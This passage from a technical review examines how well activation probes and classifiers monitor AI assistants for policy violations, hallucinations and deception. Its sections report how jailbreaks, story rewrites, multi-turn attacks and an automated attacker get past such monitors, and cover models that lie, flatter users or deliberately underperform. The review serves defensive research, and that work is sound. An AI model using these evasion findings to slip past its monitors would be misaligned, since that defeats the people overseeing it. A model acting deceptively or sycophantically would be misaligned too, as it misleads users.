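which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One test per clause can prove little, as the first row shows. An operator would need about 27,300 tests to establish the 1% bound separately for each rule in a 91-rule policy.

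Near-copies of a prompt don't count as independent tests. If someone wrote 30 questions about tax and a language model reworded each one ten times, the assistant might treat all ten versions of a question alike. In the worst case, 300 passes would count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the scoring catches every failure. If the HarmBench classifier's count for Gemma-7B was correct, Llama Guard caught at most 23% of the failures. With a judge that caught 23%, 300 apparent passes would only put the true failure rate below about 4.3%.

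Above all, the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. POLARIS draws its tests from walks through a graph, so even a perfect result would give no bound for the questions candidates really ask. A random sample of 300 real requests would give such a bound, but it could easily miss rare topics. If one request in 1,000 asks for tax advice, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none. The operator could then claim that fewer than 1% of all requests lead to forbidden tax advice, which would be true even if the assistant answered every tax question. To learn how the assistant handles those questions, the operator has to sample from real requests for tax advice.

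A clean run also loses its value if developers use the same tests to repair the system. Suppose the assistant fails 12 of the 300 prompts, and its developers change its instructions until it passes them all. They then need new prompts to estimate how it handles other prompts. Even a bound from new prompts would not apply to someone trying to get around the policy, because they can try many wordings and reuse one that works.

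## How well do probes detect forbidden requests?

Probes catch most forbidden requests that resemble their training examples, and they can perform nearly as well as a language model used as a judge with a tiny fraction of the compute. They perform worse, and less predictably, on requests that come from a different source than the training examples or have a disguised purpose.

### Requests for cyberattacks

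The most detailed results for a commercial model come from Kramár and colleagues, who trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because a programmer looking for security holes in her own software may ask almost the same question as someone trying to break into another company's. The study covers requests, including multi-turn conversations, but not responses.

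The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. For example, their ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product and their ordinary traffic for testing came from another. The test data has nine parts:

- Two parts are ordinary requests, either short or combined with enough computer code to fill most of Gemini's maximum input.
- Two parts are harmless security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened. One part has short questions and the other has longer conversations that never become malicious.
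- Five parts are attacks: short requests, requests placed before, after or inside a large amount of code, conversations that start innocently and turn malicious, requests modified with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

To compare methods by a single number, the researchers use a weighted error. Their published totals match a calculation that first averages the error rates within each of these three groups:

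weighted error = (50 × false alarms on ordinary requests + 2 × false alarms on security questions + 5 × missed attacks) / 57

Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a model judge, wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of ordinary requests and 16.9% of harmless security questions, and missed 11.5% of attacks. Its weighted error is therefore (50 × 0.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 11.5)/57 = 2.04%, which is not the share of requests it gets wrong. A method that missed a fifth of all attacks but made no other mistakes would have a weighted error of only 1.75%.

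The table compares Flash with three probes. The selected probe combines attention with a ten-token window, and the linear probe averages its token scores.

| Test data | Flash as judge | Selected probe | Attention probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Short ordinary requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Long ordinary requests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Short security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
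| Security conversations | 19.7% | 11.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Requests in long inputs | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.04% | 2.64% | 3.53% | 6.18% |

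The selected probe is clearly better than the linear one. It had the lower weighted error every time the researchers resampled their training runs. It did slightly worse than Flash, but that difference is less certain because the error bars are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. A better prompt might have helped the judge, but the researchers tried eight alternatives and none reduced both its missed attacks and its false alarms.

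One version of the selected probe uses the same trained weights but takes each head's highest token score. Its weighted error is 2.50%, which is lower than the smaller Flash Lite's 3.71% but higher than Flash's 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.21%. Kramár and colleagues write that this version outperforms all the language models, but their results don't show this.

The claim may be left over from the researchers' earlier weighting, which counted missed attacks a fifth as much. Under that weighting, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the version named in the claim had an error of 0.95%, slightly worse than Pro's.

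The ranking depends on the weights partly because a probe has an adjustable threshold, while the judges only gave yes-or-no answers. With the earlier weights, the selected probe had a stricter threshold for flagging and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of short ordinary requests, but it missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

### Attacks inside long inputs

The probes differ most on attacks surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 such attacks, of which the linear probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe seven. All three were trained on short inputs and performed similarly on short attacks, so a test without long inputs would have made the linear probe look much better than it was.

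A probe can easily catch attacks in long inputs if it flags nearly everything. One version of MultiMax with 20 heads caught every attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. A linear probe with an exponential moving average missed only 1.7% of the attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless inputs. The selected probe is useful because it missed few attacks and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless inputs.

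An ordinary attention probe can also learn to handle long inputs. When Kramár and colleagues included long inputs in its training data, it missed 1.3% of the attacks, and its weighted error of 2.38% was the lowest of any probe in the main comparison. The selected probe came close without training on long inputs, which takes much more compute.

The window didn't help on public classification tasks in which the training and test data came from the same source. On those tasks, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, slightly above the 0.979 of the version with a window.

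### Attacks spread over a conversation or hidden in a story

The selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. Only 41 of the probe's 3,175 training texts were such attacks, so more examples might help. The probe's design may also contribute, because a ten-token window can't directly combine a clue in the first turn with another in the fifth. The probe depends on the model's activations to carry the first clue forward.

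Here, too, a low miss rate can be misleading. The linear probe with the moving average missed only 5% of these attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations.

The difference between jailbreaks and stories is even larger. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the attacks that used known jailbreaks but 42% of those rewritten as stories. This may be because some of the jailbreaks only add text to the end of a request, which leaves the original wording for the probe to detect, while a story can replace that wording altogether. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

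The researchers tested how easily an automated attacker could find a story that got a harmful request past the monitor. An attempt succeeded only if the monitor missed it and Gemini's answer was harmful. To judge whether the answer was harmful, they compared it with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This ruled out stories that got past the monitor only because they had made the request harmless.

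The attacker succeeded in 20% of single attempts, and in 26% after AlphaEvolve improved the attacker's instructions. Showing the attacker the results of its earlier attempts helped no more than letting it start over each time. If each new attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.74⁵, or 78%. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others.

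### High-stakes conversations

The Gemini probes were trained on requests chosen by security experts, which many operators won't have. In a study presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, McKenzie and colleagues used only synthetic examples from GPT-4o to train probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which an answer could have serious consequences. They then tested whether the probes would work on unfamiliar data.

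The test data came from six outside collections, which included medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, mental health discussions, prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and artificial examples of an assistant using software tools. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. They beat prompted models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but not those with 27 and 70 billion. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the medium-sized models they matched, assuming the activations were already available.

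The results are weaker when false alarms are limited to 1%. At that threshold, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that a probe could select conversations for a closer look.

GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. People who checked a sample of the remaining labels mostly agreed with them. Discarding ambiguous conversations also made the tests easier than real traffic. An operator can't discard them, so the probe would probably have a lower AUROC in use.

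Whether a request is high-stakes doesn't determine whether a policy forbids it. A nurse might ask a hospital's assistant for the maximum safe dose of a drug, a high-stakes question that the hospital may have built the assistant to answer. If the hospital's policy forbids restaurant recommendations, a request for a good pizzeria breaks the policy even though nothing serious depends on the answer. The study is good evidence that a probe can recognise a broad property in unfamiliar text, but an operator would still need another check to decide which high-stakes requests to refuse.

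A few examples from the operator's own service can help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes further on labelled conversations from the same collections as the test data. As few as 32 examples clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But that model received no such examples, and the researchers didn't give their text classifiers the same extra training, which might have improved them just as much.

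The researchers also wrote roughly 100 prompts to mislead the probe. In one, a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classified this as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Humour lowered its scores for some serious requests, and it misclassified prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". These examples can't show how often such mistakes happen, but they suggest that the probe relied partly on individual words.

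### Do probes learn meaning or surface cues?

A probe can perform well by detecting a writing style or a few alarming words, if these occur with forbidden requests in both the training and test data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests mostly do this.

They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last token's activation in the final layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmless training requests came from the Alpaca collection, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested each probe on new requests from the same collections and on three collections not used in training, the harmless Dolly and the malicious HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the share of correct verdicts across the seven models.

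| Malicious requests in training | Same collections | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Probes that were almost perfect on familiar collections missed most of the malicious requests in unfamiliar ones. The form of the requests might explain much of this. The harmless requests in Alpaca are instructions, while the malicious ones in ForbiddenQuestions are questions. A probe that learned to treat questions as malicious and instructions as harmless would do very well on both collections but miss nearly everything in AdvBench, where most requests are instructions.

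Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in several ways. First, they trained simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. On familiar datasets, these were right 84% to 100% of the time, usually more than 95%. A high score on such data therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned anything about harm, though it also doesn't prove that the probe uses the same words as the simple classifier.

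In a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious requests with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original collections still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless copies as malicious.

GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless copies of AdvBench and HarmBench requests without changing their meaning. The probes classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased requests as harmless, compared with 21% to 37% before. Both versions were harmless, so the difference must come from how the requests were written.

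These copies weren't always natural. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and in one example "launder money" became "lauder clothes". Some of the false alarms may therefore be due to nonsensical wording. But in a further test, the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of natural sentences from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

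Changing the probe didn't solve the problem. Results were similar with the first or middle layer, and with logistic regression or a small neural network. The neural network did somewhat better on the rephrased copies of AdvBench (90% compared with 83%), but all three classifiers did badly before the rephrasing.

When the researchers asked three of the language models themselves to classify requests from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench as harmful or not, they were right at least 96.5% of the time. A model may compute whether a request is harmful only when prompted to. If so, the activations at the end of an ordinary request wouldn't contain a clear answer. This fits David and Fomin's finding that adding a classification instruction helps probes on unfamiliar collections of requests. They tested only chat-style requests, so the instruction might not help as much with code or records of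 an agent's actions.

### Why other studies found better transfer

The failures Wang and colleagues reported in *False Sense of Security* seem hard to reconcile with the average AUROC above 0.91 that McKenzie and colleagues found on unfamiliar data. One reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues counted correct verdicts at a fixed threshold, while AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

Suppose a probe scores forbidden requests in its training data near +3 and permitted ones near −3, so its developers set the threshold at 0. On a new collection, the forbidden requests score near −1 and the permitted ones near −5. The AUROC is still 1, because every forbidden request scores higher than every permitted one. But all the scores are below 0, so the probe misses every forbidden request. Moving the threshold to −3 would let the probe catch them without flagging the permitted ones.

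Wang and colleagues report no AUROCs for their tests, so their results don't show how much of the failure a new threshold would have fixed. A new threshold probably wouldn't have fixed all of it, because a probe's ranking can also be poor on unfamiliar sources, as it was in David and Fomin's tests on Gemma without an added instruction.

The training data also differed. Wang and colleagues combined one harmless collection with one malicious one, so a probe could easily learn to tell the collections apart. McKenzie and colleagues designed their examples to avoid such shortcuts. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in their training data. Even their linear probe flagged only 11% of such questions in the short test set, while catching 86% of the short attacks. Those test questions may have been easier than XSTest's, but the result suggests that a probe can learn not to flag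 requests just for containing alarming words if its training includes harmless requests that contain them.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether probes rely on surface cues. Its linear probes for harmful requests clearly beat word matching on prompts designed to defeat word matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also didn't work on another.

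The same paper reports that the probes transferred well from one model to another. In each of four model families, the researchers trained the probes on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then applied them to a chat model and a reasoning model developed from it. The AUROC stayed similar, although the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

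A probe can still be useful after such a rotation. If the average activations of harmful and harmless requests are a distance *D* apart along the new direction, a probe that still uses the old one measures a gap of *D* × cos 35°, or 0.82*D*. That is often enough to rank most requests correctly if the scores within each group don't become more spread out. But the rotation can also shift all the scores up or down, so the old threshold may no longer work.

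A probe that ranks varied requests well can still do poorly on very similar ones, as Schwarz's tests on matched pairs showed. An operator who forbids a whole topic may never notice this weakness, but one who forbids only certain requests about the topic will encounter it often.

How well a probe transfers also depends on what it has to detect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) compared three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. For each property, he trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. The table gives the median AUROCs for synthetic conversations and for examples from existing datasets.

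| Property | Other kinds, synthetic | Other kinds, existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Reply that could injure someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

McKenzie and colleagues may therefore have succeeded partly because of the property they chose to detect. Situations seem to be high-stakes for similar reasons. Replies, by contrast, can fail to follow an instruction in unrelated ways, such as refusing without a good reason or contradicting a document the user supplied, and learning to detect one of these failures helps little with detecting another.

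When Checkervarty trained probes on examples from the test collections themselves, the average AUROC was about 0.98 for all three properties, so the low numbers don't mean that the activations lack the necessary information. Most of the tests for dangerous replies paired a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that recognised only the topic would have done no better than chance on those tests.

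Probes don't need many examples of each kind of conversation. Typically, 7 to 11 synthetic examples of the same kind as the test data were enough to achieve half of the possible improvement. A company whose policy has several unrelated rules would probably gain more from a few dozen examples for each rule than from thousands for one of them.

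## Why are open-ended responses hard to check with probes?

A request is complete by the time a probe scores it, but the model generates a response one token at a time, and users may read it as it appears. A response can also break a policy by leaving something out or being false, and both are hard to detect from the activations of individual tokens.

Suppose a bookshop's assistant has four rules. It must not reveal the ending of a detective novel to a customer who hasn't finished it. It may quote a few lines of a book but not a whole page. If it recommends a horror novel, it must add that the book is unsuitable for children. And it must not make false statements about books.

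### What makes a growing answer hard to judge

Suppose a customer asks why a novel is so popular, and the answer begins, "Many readers suspect the victim's brother". It could continue with "but there are several surprises", or give away the ending with "and they are right". A probe that flags the text at "brother" would block many permitted answers. If it flags the text only at "right", the customer has already read the ending, unless the software holds back the latest text, which makes everyone wait a little longer.

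The training labels add to the problem because each one covers a whole exchange. If a 300-token answer reveals the ending in its last 12 tokens, the label marks the whole exchange as forbidden. The first 288 tokens could also open a permitted answer, but a training method that copies the label to every token treats them as forbidden too. People could label each token instead, but this would take far longer, and they might disagree about whether the violation starts at "brother" or at "right".

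For the rule on quotations, there may be no such point. Each sentence of a copied page would be a permitted quotation by itself, and only the total amount breaks the rule. A probe that looks for one suspicious passage can't detect this unless the model's activations reflect how much it has already quoted. Safety policies can also depend on the amount of detail. Cunningham and colleagues count a test answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many criteria for useful detail as the answer from a model without safeguards does.

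Whether an answer breaks the policy can depend on its purpose as much as its detail. A summary that includes the ending is fine for a customer who has finished the novel and wants to discuss it with her book club, but it breaks the policy for a customer who is on chapter three. Probes did poorly on Schwarz's matched pairs of requests, and responses that differ only in purpose should be at least as difficult.

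Some sentences violate a policy only in the context of the request. For example, "Yes, you're right" reveals nothing by itself, but it gives away the ending if the customer has just asked, "Is it the brother?"

Finally, an answer that recommends a horror novel without the note about children may contain no objectionable words. Every sentence would be acceptable if the note followed, so a probe could not find the violation at any token.

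### Training a probe to give a running verdict

The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with the problems of timing and labels by producing a verdict after every token. If *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, the verdict after token *t* is the average of the last *m* scores:

*u*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + *s*ₜ)/*m*

Cunningham and colleagues set *m* to 16 in training, so a single stray token has little effect.

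An ordinary training method would compare each of these verdicts with the label for the whole exchange and average the losses. But suppose many answers in the training data open with the same harmless sentences, and half of them go on to reveal an ending. The probe would then get its lowest loss by giving the opening a probability of 0.5, although nothing forbidden has happened yet. The researchers avoid this by giving more weight to the positions with the highest verdicts:

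loss = Σₜ *a*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, σ(*u*ₜ)), where *a*ₜ = exp(*u*ₜ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(*u*ᵢ/τ)

Here *y* is the label for the exchange, σ is the sigmoid function, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss used for other probes. Both sums start at the first position with a full window. A very large τ makes the weights almost equal, while a very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest verdict. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

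The table shows the effect on two imaginary answers, each with a running verdict of −4 at 90 positions and +4 at the other ten. With τ = 1, the ten +4 positions get 99.7% of the weight.

| Answer | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the researchers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: reveals the ending at the ten high positions | 3.62 | 0.03 |
| Permitted: the ten high verdicts are mistakes | 0.42 | 4.01 |

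With equal weights, the probe gets a large penalty for correctly treating the opening of the forbidden answer as harmless. The researchers' weights almost remove this penalty. They also make the penalty for the false alarm in the permitted answer nearly ten times as large, which suits a live check because a single alarm can stop everything that follows. The training data must still include permitted answers with similar openings, or the probe could learn to treat the opening itself as a sign of a violation.

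To find out how much each part contributed, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with and without it on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these people. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations.

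The probe with neither the window nor the weights let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and the probe with both did best. When that probe also used every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. That version nearly matched a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The researchers also tried using the highest verdict so far as the prediction at each position. This is closer to a live check, where an alarm can't be taken back, but each prediction then trains the probe on only one position, which can make learning harder. Another version gradually switched from the ordinary verdicts to the highest verdict during training. The weighted loss did better than both.

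These tests count an attack as stopped if the probe raises an alarm at any point in the answer, even in the last sentence, when the user could already have read everything before it. The results therefore don't measure how often the probe raised an alarm in time. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting may make the safeguards look better than they are.

### When required text is missing

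This training method doesn't help with the missing note about children. If the assistant usually puts the note at the end, a correct answer and one without the note can be identical up to where the note should start. The loss penalizes high scores anywhere in the correct answer, so the probe learns to give all that text low scores. The same text in the answer without the note produces the same activations, so it gets the same low scores.

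The two answers are identical until one continues with the note and the other ends. A probe could learn to react to the token that marks the end, but averaging over the window would almost cancel that reaction. If the previous 15 tokens score −4 each, the end token would need to score above +60 to bring the average above zero.

It would be easier to train a probe that recognises the note, and to raise an alarm if an answer recommending a horror novel ends without it. In GAVEL, this could be written as the rule "recommends a horror novel AND NOT warns that it is unsuitable for children". The software must wait until the answer ends to apply the rule, or it would raise an alarm as soon as the assistant named the novel. An operator who wants an earlier verdict could tell the assistant to begin with the note, so that its absence is clear after one sentence.

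### Checking a response together with its request

A text classifier that receives only "Yes, you're right" can't detect that the assistant has revealed an ending, but the activations a probe uses also reflect the customer's question.

Cunningham and colleagues compared separate checks with an exchange check, which gives some idea of how much this context helps, although they used text classifiers rather than probes. They counted a serious failure whenever a paid tester found a method that produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

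| | Separate checks | Exchange check |
|---|---|---|
| What the software checks | The request, then the response alone | The request, then the response together with the request |
| Model behind the request check | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Model behind the response check | A smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
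| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Failures that covered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |

The exchange check had the lower failure rate, but context may not be the only reason. It also used a larger model to check responses, which increased its compute by about 50%. The protected models differed too, but Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

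The difference could also be due to chance. If both arrangements had the same true failure rate and the failures were independent, the exchange check would have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. A later system that also used exchange checks had a similar failure rate (5 serious failures in 569,000 queries). This makes a real improvement more likely, although that system's testers had partly different questions and incentives.

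### False statements and what the model represents as false

To enforce its rule against false statements, the bookshop needs to know whether a statement is false. Many probes for truth or lying are instead meant to detect whether the model represents the statement as false.

| Situation | Is the answer false? | Does the model represent it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the wrong year, 1961, and gives it | Yes | No |
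| The model has learned the right year but agrees with a customer who insists on 1961 | Yes | Probably |
| The model has learned 1961 but is told to give a wrong year, and picks 1963 | No | Yes |

Even a perfect detector of what the model represents as false would miss the mistake in the first row and raise a false alarm in the last. Reading the activations more accurately cannot prevent these errors, because the mistake is in what the model has learned.

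*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that such mistakes are hard to detect. The researchers had two models complete about 12,000 short factual statements and sorted the wrong completions into two groups. In the first, the model relied on a strong association with the subject, for example by saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he has many connections. In the second, the model had little information about the subject and produced something plausible. To tell the groups apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

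With LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token separated the poorly informed errors from correct completions with an AUROC of 0.93. A probe trained specifically on errors based on strong associations separated them from correct completions with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probes seem to detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it does both when it answers correctly and when it makes a familiar mistake. The associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. A bookshop's probe might therefore catch an invented detail about an obscure novelist but miss a common misconception about a famous one.

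People can make the same kind of mistake. Cheang and colleagues give an example of a correct completion in which Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Probes for invented facts in long answers

A long answer may mix dozens of true and false claims, while a short completion contains only one. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) made the problem manageable by looking only for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. It is clear where an entity appears in the text, so each of its tokens can have its own label.

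The researchers collected long answers from several models. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers treated the last two groups as invented, which made the labels less reliable because a real but obscure book could count as invented if the search found nothing. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In another test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling method caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

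The probe is linear and uses one layer near the end of the model. Its training loss has two parts. One compares each token's score with its label, and the other uses only the highest score within each entity. During training, the weight gradually moves from the first part to the second. This helps because the error may be in a single token, such as the last two digits of the year in "born in 2002".

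The researchers also trained a stronger version that adds LoRA adapters to the model. Unlike a linear probe, these adapters can change the model's own answers, but a penalty during training kept the changes very small with little loss of accuracy. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, with recall at a 10% false positive rate in brackets. Semantic entropy takes more compute because it generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

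| Test material | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) | 0.71 (39%) |
| Long medical answers, new to the probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.60 (26%) |
| Short quiz answers | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| Mathematical solutions, new to the probe | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) | 0.79 (40%) |

Short answers are easier to check, but probes trained only on them scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did. More training data didn't close the gap. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, they scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short answers. A probe trained on quiz questions because they are easy to label will therefore probably work less well on essays.

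The probes also worked on other models' text. When the researchers ran one model's answers through a second model and used the second model's probe, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe that depended on a model's private record of having invented something shouldn't work this well on another model's text, so these probes seem to rely largely on features that any similar model computes when it reads an unfamiliar or implausible name.

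Even the best results are too weak for many uses. At a 10% false positive rate, the probes with LoRA still miss more than a quarter of the invented entities in long answers, and a long answer contains many entities that could each raise a false alarm. In one experiment, the software replaced an answer with an admission of ignorance when a token's score was too high. Reducing false answers meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct ones.

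Many false statements also contain no invented entity. If the assistant credits a real novel to the wrong author, both exist and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues' labelling method sometimes marks a longer phrase in such cases, but they didn't design it to detect false relations, reasoning errors or conflicts with a supplied document.

A bookshop whose assistant answers from a catalogue will care whether the answers conflict with it. RAGTruth is a public collection of answers in which people marked where they departed from the documents supplied. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on RAGTruth, including probes, and all had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. The trained probes learned from only about 400 RAGTruth examples, so more data might help. On HaluBench, a collection with questions from several fields, the best two probes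 reached about 0.91.

Earlier high scores on RAGTruth may have had little to do with detecting errors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that one of RAGTruth's three tasks, turning structured data into text, produced far more errors than the others. With LLaMA-2 7B, 86% of the answers from this task contained an error, compared with 46% of summaries. A rule that marked every answer from this task as wrong and all others as right had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of a leading detector.

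Their linear probe scored 0.80 across the whole collection but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. When they trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, another collection of questions about supplied texts, the AUROC was 0.51. *PARALLAX* found a different shortcut in four other collections, where the prompts included the correct answer. On one of them, simply comparing the texts gave an AUROC of 0.98.

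### Probes for lies and deception

Probes for deception have produced some of the highest scores in the field. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. Kumar obtained similar scores on Gemma 3 models and then examined what his probes had learned.

In his main dataset, an instruction tells the model to answer factual questions either truthfully or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the right answer despite being told to lie. If the probe detected false statements, it should have treated these answers as honest. But with the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for these correct answers. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive, or just the instruction. An operator who used it to find false statements would also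 get alarms for many true ones.

Kumar's probes also transferred poorly from one kind of deception to another. The table gives AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the last dataset, the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe.

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Deceptive role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
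| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 is much worse than guessing. It means the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.85, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to reverse them.

Style caused similar failures. When the model answered in unusual styles, such as slang or Shakespearean English, the standard probe for the largest model fell to chance. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the probe's average AUROC on four others was 0.98, so the activations still contained the necessary information. This result doesn't show that training on varied styles would help the probe detect a new kind of lie.

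In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of lie could detect others, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks trained on instructed lies about simple facts. With the most data and all the available layers, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the same kind of lie and 0.67 on others. One of the other tests used cases where the model changed its usual answer because the question suggested that answer could cause harm. The probes did no better than chance on this test with Llama and Mistral.

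Training probes on more than about 560 examples of instructed lies often made them slightly worse at detecting other lies, even though they kept getting better at detecting instructed ones. The probes probably learned more features specific to their training data, such as traces of the instruction to lie. Testing them only on instructed lies would make the extra data seem helpful.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found better transfer between different kinds of truth. Probes trained on any one of facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics worked on the other four, and on most tests in which a model lied to reach a goal. They almost entirely failed to detect flattering lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert (AUROC of about 0.55). The bookshop's assistant would be telling this kind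 of lie if it accepted 1961 because the customer said she was a professor of literature.

A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. So the model does represent something that its true and honest answers have in common, but training on one kind isn't enough to find it. The combined training data included flattering lies, though, so this result doesn't show that the probe would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data.

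Researchers can also try to remove the parts of the activations specific to the training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used a language model to identify directions in the activations that seemed to reflect deception in general, and trained probes on those alone. In a task about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test data, compared with 25% in a task about deliberately poor performance.

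A probe that transfers well to new topics can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history, but acknowledges that the probe may have recognised the template that all the lies shared. Small changes in form can also make a probe fail. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the test sentences for an early truth probe, its accuracy fell to chance, according to Dubanowska and colleagues. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the two concluded in 2023 that lie-detection probes are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

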